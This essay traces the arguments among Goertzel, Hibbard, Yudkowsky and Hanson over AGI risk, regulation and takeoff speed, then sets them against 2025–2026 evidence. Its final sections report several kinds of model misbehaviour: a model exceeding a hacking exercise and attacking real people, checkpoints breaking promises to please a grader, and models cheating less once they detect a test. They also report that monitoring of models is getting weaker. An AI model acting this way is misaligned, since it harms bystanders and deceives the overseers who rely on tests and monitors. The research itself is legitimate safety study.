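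In the 2015 review, Goertzel tended to agree that an AGI that started with human-friendly goals and could modify itself freely would probably end up with different ones, much as he had feared in 2002. He partly agreed that the new goals would have little in common with human values. But he did not accept that human extinction would then be quite likely, because nobody could know what such beings would do, and they might go elsewhere and leave people alone.

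That is a good objection to anyone who claims near-certainty. It is a weaker defence of building AI, because Goertzel had no argument that catastrophe was unlikely either, and someone who cannot estimate the odds may reasonably decline to take the risk. He also needed reasons to think that waiting for a proof was hopeless and had serious drawbacks.

### Why he thought proof infeasible

Some of Goertzel's objections to provable safety would apply to any proof about the physical world. Goertzel pointed out that a theorem about an ideal computer covers a real one only if current physics is right, and physicists revise their theories. Goertzel also argued that a proof could not rule out an alien race that was waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before eating it. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand has the same two limits, yet people still rely on bridges. The Institute could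 have answered both objections by asking for less than certainty.

Goertzel's point about goals is harder to answer. A proof that an AI will always pursue some goal *G* is useful only if somebody can write down a *G* that would make the AI safe, and he thought human values were too fuzzy and changeable for this. People mostly know them through practice and empathy rather than as statements. He concluded that an AGI would best learn them by living with people, a process whose results are hard to guarantee. But the fuzziness of human values would also make it hard to check whether the AGI had learned them.

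He also doubted that anyone could prove much about a system that could run on real hardware. He thought GOLEM, his design for an AI that might keep its original goals while rewriting itself, was a possible path to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He strongly suspected, based on neuroscience and his own design work, that any general intelligence with limited resources would have to be partly unpredictable.

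### Toddlers first, then a decision

In place of proof, Goertzel proposed a programme in four steps:

1. Build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters, and robot maids and butlers.
2. Study them by experiment, looking at their ethics as well as their thinking.
3. Use the results, together with conceptual work, to reach a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics.
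4. Let humanity decide collectively what to do next.

Goertzel left the final decision open. People might go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and keep dangerous technologies under control. Whichever they chose, they would know far more than they did in 2010. He wanted people to decide whether to pause after the toddlers existed, whereas Yudkowsky wanted builders to hold back before that.

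Goertzel did not say who would make the collective decision or how. In the same essay he insisted that the human race was "not going to voluntarily halt technological progress", whatever he or anyone else did. If he was right, the option to pause was not worth much. He could have answered that a robot butler caught deceiving its owner would persuade people to pause when no essay could, but he did not make that argument. He did admit that his plan could put early AGIs in the hands of people who would misuse them or rush to build a superhuman one.

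Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, doubted the Nanny idea because he thought building one would probably require a way to keep an AI's goals fixed while it radically rewrote itself, and nobody had found one. Goertzel replied that a Nanny could be well above human intelligence without being built to rewrite itself radically.

### What each side conceded in 2012

Muehlhauser began his 2012 dialogue with Goertzel by listing what they agreed on: AGI was likely that century, it was a potential existential risk, and making it turn out well would take careful effort. Goertzel found it almost obvious that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" (runaway self-improvement by AIs) *could* destroy everything people value. But he objected that people around the Institute told him in person that it almost certainly *would*, then retreated to the milder claim when he asked for reasons.

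He asked the Institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied the same day that many at the Institute held the view, but that nobody had yet published a clear and formal case for it that satisfied him. He promised to work through the arguments and write up the case for whatever he ended up believing.

Goertzel said he would stop his work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would "most probably" be destructive to humanity, but not because of other people's intuitions. Taken literally, this meant that even a sound argument for a one-in-five chance of extinction would not have been enough to stop him.

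Goertzel and Muehlhauser had also discussed a superintelligence whose only goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a machine would be unlikely to change its goal, because a change would not serve the goal it already had. Goertzel thought that no real mind could get by on explicit goals alone, so the machine would drift away from such a stupid one, but he also conceded that he had no rigorous argument for this. In 2002 he had feared that the same kind of drift would carry an AI away from Friendliness. Both predictions can be true, but drift is reassuring only if it tends toward goals that are good for people, and Goertzel's support for that was a feeling that some goals were out of step with "the Cosmos".

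Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, defended early building on different grounds. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In such a system, experience produces new goals that do not follow logically from the ones its designers gave it. Wang concluded that a friendly AI would be mainly the result of education, and that nobody could design a safe one, just as nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He argued that people would learn how to educate AGIs mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs", so they could not solve safety before they knew how to build an AGI.

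Muehlhauser accepted that an AGI would keep changing its intermediate goals, but he expected it to protect its final ones. He added that much safety work, such as finding out what humans want, could be done without an AGI. When Wang said that more safety could come only from more research on all related topics, Muehlhauser asked whether that also held for research on making the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier to humans. Wang did not address the comparison, but answered that nobody yet had the evidence to ask others to slow down.

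Both men acknowledged problems with their own approaches. Muehlhauser said of Friendly AI that "it looks impossible right now", but defended working on it because it might be the only way to a good future. Wang said that even control over an AGI's upbringing could not guarantee safety, and that an AGI with good goals could still do damage through ignorance in a new situation. If neither education nor design can make an AGI safe, a cautious person might decide not to build one. A commenter under the dialogue made roughly this point, writing that people are terrible at educating children, who often grow up to be awful. Another replied that they rarely grow up to be Genghis Khan, and a third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

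### The cost of waiting

Goertzel also argued that more people would die if AGI were delayed, since many die every day and advanced AGI would surely help to cure diseases and lengthen life. Those who hold it back over speculative worries, he wrote in 2010, are "killing my grandma". He was parodying a commenter who had compared building AGI to the Holocaust, but he was serious about the underlying point.

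Bostrom (2003) had already worked through a much larger version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste*, estimating how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With 10 trillion stars and 10 billion people around each, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. That is a strong reason to hurry, but Bostrom pointed out that extinction would lose all of those lives, whereas a delay loses only the ones at the start. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if humanity's future lasts just one billion, 1% of it is ten million years. He therefore concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

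This result assumes that we should maximise total well-being and that a happy life that never comes into existence is as great a loss as any other. Many people reject that. On what Bostrom called a "person-affecting" view, our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and extinction is bad because of what it does to them. Someone who holds this view and thinks living people have some chance of greatly extended lives must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first. Goertzel's grandmother matters on both views, but saving her can outweigh a small rise in the risk of extinction only on the person-affecting view.

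This greatly changes how much delay is worth accepting for a given gain in safety. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, out of some 8.2 billion. One percentage point of extinction risk therefore amounts to 82 million expected deaths among people now alive, about as many as die in sixteen months. If AGI would immediately end the daily deaths and every death counts equally, a person who cares only about those now alive should accept up to sixteen months of delay for each percentage point of risk removed. Goertzel recognised the difference in his 2015 review, where he wrote that it mattered greatly to him personally whether a good AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300, but that it might not matter much to society as a whole.

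Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the question but considered only people alive today, leaving future generations to later work. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, but with it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them an average of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%.

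A gamble can raise average life expectancy and still be unacceptable. At a risk of 96%, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, but everyone dies at once in 96 cases out of 100. In the model, 1,400 years of life also count as 35 times as good as 40, which is far from obvious. When Bostrom allowed for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay was usually less than ten years, though it was longer if the initial risk was very high and research made slow progress. If research made almost no progress, waiting did little to lower the risk, and people were dying in the meantime.

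Goertzel saw the Institute's programme as close to that last case. Bostrom's ten million years is the delay worth accepting to reduce risk by one percentage point, and it gives no reason to wait if waiting does not reduce risk. Goertzel thought that theory alone would teach little about AGI ethics, and he expected AGI to protect humanity from other dangerous technologies. If he was right on both counts, even someone who cared about every future generation should have wanted the AGI toddlers built. But if he was wrong, and a year or two of theory could have reduced risk by several percentage points, someone who cared only about people now alive should have wanted him to wait.

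## The view that elected governments should decide

Hibbard thought elected governments should make the decision about building an AGI. Otherwise, he argued, whoever owned the most powerful machines would give them goals that suited the owners. Yudkowsky left the decision to the conscience of each team, and Goertzel left it to humanity as a whole without proposing any procedure. When Hibbard made this case in 2003, people in these circles had already been arguing for three years about whether to stop the research altogether.

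### Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that a single accident or attack could keep spreading. A news report on the website of IATP, an agricultural policy institute, quotes him comparing his position to that of the physicists who built the atomic bomb. It also quotes him as writing that "the only realistic alternative I see" was relinquishment, meaning limits on technologies that were too dangerous.

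The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped to alert Joy to these dangers, and often defended him against people who thought such machines impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) rejected the idea of giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology resulted from a trend toward smaller parts in every industry, so there was no single project to cancel. He also thought a broad ban would deprive sick people of future treatments and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, was harsher, calling global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*.

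Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, backed by regulators. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build a machine that can copy itself in the wild. In one design he cited, each machine must get its copying instructions from a secure central server, which can block the request. He took some comfort from computer viruses, estimating their damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit of the computers and networks they infect. But each virus helps defenders prepare for the next, and they would not have that chance with a danger that might strike only once.

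Fine-grained rules also need something an inspector can check. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky contrasted AI with nanotechnology. An inspector can find out whether a self-copying machine encrypts its blueprint, but he saw no way to verify that programmers had avoided fooling themselves while teaching an AI its goals. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring well-organised code, which programmers who did not understand the idea would satisfy with code that only looked well organised. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could verify and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI. He thought a review board would help only if it understood the problem better than at least one of the leading projects, and that it would impose its errors on all the others. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge the work.

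### Hibbard's case for regulation

Hibbard called this neglect of politics a "fundamental error" in his critique of 9 May 2003. Yudkowsky was relying on the cleverest researchers to get Friendliness right, but Hibbard replied that the researchers would not choose the goals. He argued that the dangerous AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments that wanted profits or military power. A well-meaning inventor could not prevent this, because the breakthrough would be published, sold or seized. Hibbard pointed out that the US government had suppressed cryptography research in the 1970s. The Institute's guidelines also left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a company could define them to suit itself and still comply.

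Yudkowsky answered within hours that the danger was accident rather than greed. He said nobody yet knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values, so people who fought over which values it should have were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who learned how could easily choose a fair set. He could imagine safety rules so simple that people could follow them without understanding intelligence, but could not write them. He conceded that he might "write it off as ordinary politics" if AIs never improved themselves rapidly and officials could understand the design choices that mattered to the public.

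Goertzel thought the main division was over the speed of takeoff, since only a gradual one would leave time for regulation and peer review. He guessed that there would be a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, but he accepted that regulation would come too late if events moved too fast for governments to react. He did not want regulation yet, because he thought it would be counterproductive while nothing approached real intelligence.

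He saw three choices. Prohibition, which Joy wanted, was technically impossible and politically unlikely. If AI were left unregulated, he put the probability of an unsafe outcome "close to 1.0". That left regulation, which he called the best of the bad alternatives. His figure is as extreme as anything in the Scary Idea, and he did not derive it. He had a better answer to the worry that rules would slow down only the projects that obeyed them. An outlaw project would have to hide its computers, staff and network traffic, while a government could outspend it many times over. This argument holds as long as AGI needs enormous computers, but Yudkowsky expected rising computer power to eventually bring AI within reach of "a lone hacker in a basement".

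### One enforceable regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". They also had to believe that it would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no advocate had yet met the challenge.

Hibbard posted a draft three days later and warned that he had no experience of law or law enforcement. It covered any machine that learned, meaning that it changed its responses to inputs over time, and that could perform at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. This was 25 times the speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Such a machine would have to start with "human happiness" as its only reinforcement value, meaning the outcome its learning rewarded. Experts in human behavior would use examples to train a second program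 to measure happiness from faces, voices and body language. Harmless learning programs that needed more speed could get exemptions after an inspection, and courts would settle disputes.

He described a strict and a looser way to enforce this. Under the strict one, only a government project modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project could build such machines. Chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would detect when someone had wired large numbers of them together to work on one problem, and would then shut down unless there was an inspection certificate. The state might also allow only inspected computer centres to buy powerful chips. Police would recruit informers, since it is hard to build an AI without many people knowing. An international agency like the one for nuclear energy would coordinate inspections. The looser version would also allow licensed private projects,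 with inspectors inside the design teams and the burden of proof on the designers.

Hibbard listed ways the plan could fail. Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of his limit on computing power, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire some geniuses to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

Yudkowsky replied the same day, in a message that Hibbard quoted in his answer, that a drug that produced euphoria would satisfy the happiness rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that he would ban Hibbard's design if he were given to passing regulations. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom and meaningful work, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He said he liked hearing happiness in his wife's voice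 but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Hibbard had met half of the challenge. Officials could have enforced the inspections and the limits on chips, at least in outline. Yudkowsky's objection applies only to the part that told every builder what goal to install. If that goal was a mistake, the law would have compelled all the projects to make it. Hibbard soon gave evidence for this worry himself, in a 2004 paper proposing that an AI should keep learning what happiness looks like instead of relying on a fixed measure. If Congress had passed his draft at once, it would have required a design that he considered outdated the following year.

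### Smiles and smiley faces

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic. The chapter quoted a 2001 article in which Hibbard had proposed training a simple machine to recognise human happiness, then wiring the result into a more intelligent machine as its basic emotion. Yudkowsky's warning about a galaxy full of smiley faces was a response to this proposal.

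Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with the Army's failed tank detector, assumed an incompetent version of it, and ignored his newer work. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) expanded on the second complaint, arguing that Yudkowsky's example assumed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a person. He said these "contradictory assumptions" showed a preference for "drama over reason".

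Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiling person from a smiley face, but he was asking how it would classify them. In his example, an AI learns from three pictures of human smiles, which its teachers mark as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, which they mark as bad. At least two rules fit all fifteen pictures. Under one, only smiling people are good, and under the other, anything shaped like a smile is good. When the AI later comes across a smiley face, it can see every difference between the drawing and a person, but nothing in the drawing shows which rule its teachers had in mind. Even if it works out what they meant, it has no reason to care unless its training happened to give it the first rule.

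Yudkowsky was right that recognising what people want is different from wanting it. A swindler can know what his victims want without wanting them to have it. Hibbard's comparison with babies does not answer this objection, because babies already have human brains when they learn to love their mothers. But the example shows only that the training does not determine the AI's goal, not that the AI would end up with the wrong one.

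Hibbard was right that his proposal had changed. The 2004 version had two layers. In one, the AI would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and agreement from people would reinforce what it learned. In the other, it would learn to act in ways that made them happy. Yudkowsky saw "no relevant difference", and later suggested that the new AI might fill the galaxy with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Here too, the two men disagreed partly about how quickly AI would become powerful. Yudkowsky's objection is fair if this happens suddenly. If it happens slowly, however, people can tell the AI that the first loudspeaker does not count, which a fixed measure of happiness would not have let them do.

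They also disagreed about how to treat an opponent's old work. Yudkowsky explained that the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and that he had looked for a statement in a peer-reviewed journal because nobody should be held to a hasty email. Hibbard said he now repudiated hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version. In one such version, the AI would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would have no motive to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky called these refinements "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and kept the quotation, but he offered to add a footnote. A 2012 version of Yudkowsky's text includes the footnote, with a link to Hibbard's reply and a description of the two-layer system.

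Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012) discussed the same dispute more calmly in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Hibbard still held that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values, and Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard acknowledged that he had no proof of a technical solution and that their different assessments came from different intuitions. He was more afraid of an AI that understood its wealthy owners perfectly and helped them dominate everyone else.

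### Was it contempt for democracy?

Hibbard collected the 2003 exchange on a web page, which he ended by accusing the Institute of "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public". It reminded him of debating Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

He offered two messages as evidence. In one, Samantha Atkins, a member of SL4, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and did not deserve Hibbard's faith in them. The message was contemptuous, but Atkins did not claim to speak for the Institute. In the other, Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility", and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. His objection was about competence, and a vote cannot make a fatal design safe. He had been just as doubtful about panels of "elderly but distinguished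 scientists".

The Institute's best defence was that it did not plan to impose its own values. *Creating Friendly AI* had answered "Absolutely nobody!" to the question of who the Institute's programmers were to define Friendliness. A mature AI was supposed to give their morality no special weight. In 2004 Yudkowsky went further and proposed "collective volition", in which the AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought faster.

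But fair treatment is different from consent. *Creating Friendly AI* also suggested that a Friendly AI would probably become "one underlying operating system for the Solar System", prevent people from abusing one another, and offer each person a six-billionth share of the Solar System or the choice of staying on Earth. That may be generous, but nobody outside the project could have refused the arrangement before it began. Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce its design without governments. He doubted such a plan could work. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, predicted that if the Institute succeeded first, the US government would seize the project.

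Hibbard was right that the Institute's plan gave the public no say in a decision that would bind everyone, though "contempt" is too strong a word for most of the reasons behind it. His own plan had the same defect to a lesser degree, since American voters are only about one in twenty of the people the law would affect. He hoped for treaties and the spread of democracy. By 2012 the Institute's position had softened. Muehlhauser called the political problem very hard and was unsure whether it was harder than the technical one. He still suspected that the public could not decide such complex matters wisely, but thought experts might do just as badly. Hibbard pointed to the movements for civil rights, consumer safety and arms control.

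### The 2003 draft and the laws of 2026

Legislators eventually wrote enforceable rules for advanced AI and, like Hibbard, they used computing power to decide which systems to cover. Two examples are the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

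| | Hibbard's draft | EU AI Act | California's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second | 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training | 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training |
| Main duty | Install human happiness as the only initial value | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Publish safety plans (large developers), report critical incidents |
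| Licence needed to build | Yes, for private projects | No | No |

Hibbard limited a machine's speed, while the newer laws count the total computation used to train a model. A computer running exactly at his limit would need more than three centuries to reach the European threshold. His draft would now cover a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022 and performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the reduced precision common in AI work.

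The larger difference is that neither law specifies what an AI should value. In 2001 Yudkowsky had said that no law could both be verifiable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI. The European and Californian legislators chose requirements that a court can verify, such as reporting incidents, but a company could obey either law in full and still build something catastrophic.

Yudkowsky now asks for much more. John Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* reports that as late as 2016 he could not see how any law he might reasonably decree would delay AI for very long when computers were everywhere. But *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online companion to his 2025 book with Soares, calls for governments to ban the development of more advanced AI. It argues that the ban could be narrow, because few people have dozens of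 top AI chips at home, and suggests putting kill switches in the chips and monitoring large data centres. Hibbard had proposed similar controls in 2003, because he thought AGI would first appear in huge facilities owned by wealthy organisations. Such a ban also avoids Yudkowsky's old objection to regulators, since inspectors can look for forbidden training runs without judging whether an AI is Friendly.

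## Can dangers be learned from early systems in time?

Goertzel's AGI toddlers and Hibbard's inspectors would both have needed time. If ability rises gradually, people can catch a weak system misbehaving, find out why, and build the next one differently. If it jumps, the first serious mistake may come from a system that nobody can switch off. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over which was more likely in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

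### The company that would take over the world

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which wants to spend millions on a set of tools. Some tools help people make other tools, as a good lathe cuts the parts for a better lathe, and UberTool thinks its set will improve exceptionally fast this way. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use them to make its toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. If nothing would, he asked, why should the same plan sound reasonable for a small team of AIs?

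Hanson also gave a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse most of them had ever seen. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if the team had been able to visit the future and see modern software. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that these insights usually come from a large community of makers and users.

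Hanson counted no more than three bursts of mutual improvement that had ever changed the growth rate of the world economy for long, and he thought the winners' advantage had shrunk over time. The earliest form of life to succeed seems to have eliminated every other form, but many groups shared in the gains from farming and industry. He attributed this mainly to leaks of information, since competitors can copy what they can see. More leaks mean a smaller gap between the best project and the rest, so he expected the next big innovation to have many winners too.

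Hanson thought change could be fast. Elsewhere that year he had extrapolated from the same history that the world economy, then doubling about every fifteen years, might one day double within weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy, and Yudkowsky suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a better title for one of Hanson's posts. Leaks may stop one project from dominating the others, but they don't give anyone more time to study the systems, and firms that copy each other's designs can also copy each other's mistakes.

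### Yudkowsky's argument from recursion

Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need an invention on the scale of animal or human brains. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a tool would not behave that way.

He also chose different precedents: the first self-copying life and the human brain, rather than farming and industry. He regarded these as the two successful takeovers of the world, and said that Engelbart's work differed from them in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools may have helped his staff work faster, but the brains that designed the next tools stayed the same, whereas an AI that can write a better AI improves the designer itself.

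In a simple model, an AI's ability *y* grows at a rate of *y*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *p* measures how much each gain helps to produce the next. If *p* is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If *p* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is more than 1, each doubling takes less time, and growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it. Yudkowsky thought smooth growth unlikely for an AI improving itself, because its returns would have to diminish at just the right rate.

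The economy seems to be a counterexample, since it also reinvests its own output yet has grown fairly smoothly for two centuries. Yudkowsky answered that human brains did not change during that time, and that this kept growth steady. That is a good reason not to extrapolate from economic history, but it gives no value for *p*. Hanson said he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would gain more from past successes than human teams with tools.

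### How the forecasts compare with what happened

Hanson's view implied that many AI projects would borrow from each other and the leader would be only a little ahead. Yudkowsky thought a project with a few deep insights could start with far fewer resources and still overtake everyone. The goals of that project's AI might then determine the future, so his Institute could hope that a small team would be enough.

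Hanson was right about the number of projects. Companies made AI far more capable by training large neural networks on ever more data and computing power, which small teams could not afford. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record by a nonprofit that tests AI, added models from seven American and Chinese companies between March 2025 and May 2026. Hanson was wrong about other things. He thought copies of human brains were a more likely route to AI, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed common-sense facts into a database by hand. Neither man had predicted that neural networks would win, although Yudkowsky had feared they would, because nobody would understand why they worked.

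METR's measurements also bear on how fast AI is improving. Its staff pay skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software, and time them. They run each AI model on the same tasks and find the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, steady doubling of the time horizon fitted the data much better than doublings that came ever faster. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had sped up a little, but without very large jumps, even though companies had trained much bigger models.

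Researchers have had years to study systems that hold a conversation and write programs but can't do everything a person can. This is the gradual rise in ability that Goertzel's argument depended on. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because his argument was about what happens once AI contributes significantly to AI research, and for most of that time it contributed little.

The doubling time has also been falling. Greenblatt put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The horizon grows a hundredfold in just under four years at 210 days per doubling, but in about two and a half years at 135, so people have about a third less time to learn from each generation of models before a much stronger one arrives. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research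 were still improving rapidly and also getting harder to measure.

### AI that speeds up AI research

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how they examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

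The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Anthropic evidently believes, as Hanson did, that leaks help competitors catch up.

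Even an exact figure would not settle the debate, which depends on whether the gains compound. Suppose a company now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, and that this is enough to double its speed again. If every later doubling requires the same amount of progress, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the endless series of later doublings takes only one more year in total. But if each doubling requires twice as much progress as the one before, each takes a full year, and people have the same time to study every generation. The first case corresponds to *p* above 1 and the second to *p* equal to 1, and a single measured acceleration is compatible with both.

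Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, warned in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of the first kind leads to superintelligence within a year. Other evidence supports the second kind, or something slower. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At a success rate of 80%, the forecast tasks were 33 times as long as those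 the models managed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. If research depends heavily on judgement that AI lacks, each further doubling will be harder to achieve.

### Learning from models that misbehave

An incident in July 2026 resembled what Goertzel had in mind when he proposed studying the ethics of early systems by experiment. In a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

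In one test run, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Everyone survived, the researchers learned something specific, and UK AISI stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests. But the researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, so having several competitors did not mean that one of them had avoided the problem.

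Other experiments of 2026 are less comforting because they concern faults that ordinary tests may miss. In 2006 Yudkowsky pointed out to Hibbard that two different rules can fit every example an AI learns from. A modern version of this problem arises when a program called a "grader" scores a model's work during training. The model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards, and its behaviour looks the same as long as the two coincide.

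Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that follows its developers' wishes. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

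| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later model's behavior depended much more on what the grader seemed to reward. Goertzel could fairly say that researchers discovered this by experimenting on an existing system, and that theory had not measured it. Yudkowsky could reply that more training made the problem worse, and that such a model might score very well on a safety test precisely because it gives the answers the grader seems to reward.

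Testing also becomes less informative when a model can tell that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. The experiment tempted two Claude models to cheat, with and without an opening line telling them that the environment was measuring their behaviour. The line cut cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cheating by the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

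Anthropic's audits of another new model, Mythos 5.2, also support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the test records, Anthropic judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%.

Developers also have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. This has made good behaviour harder to interpret. UK AISI and Anthropic already disagree about whether newer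 models did better in reruns of the July exercise because of improved training or because they recognised a test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

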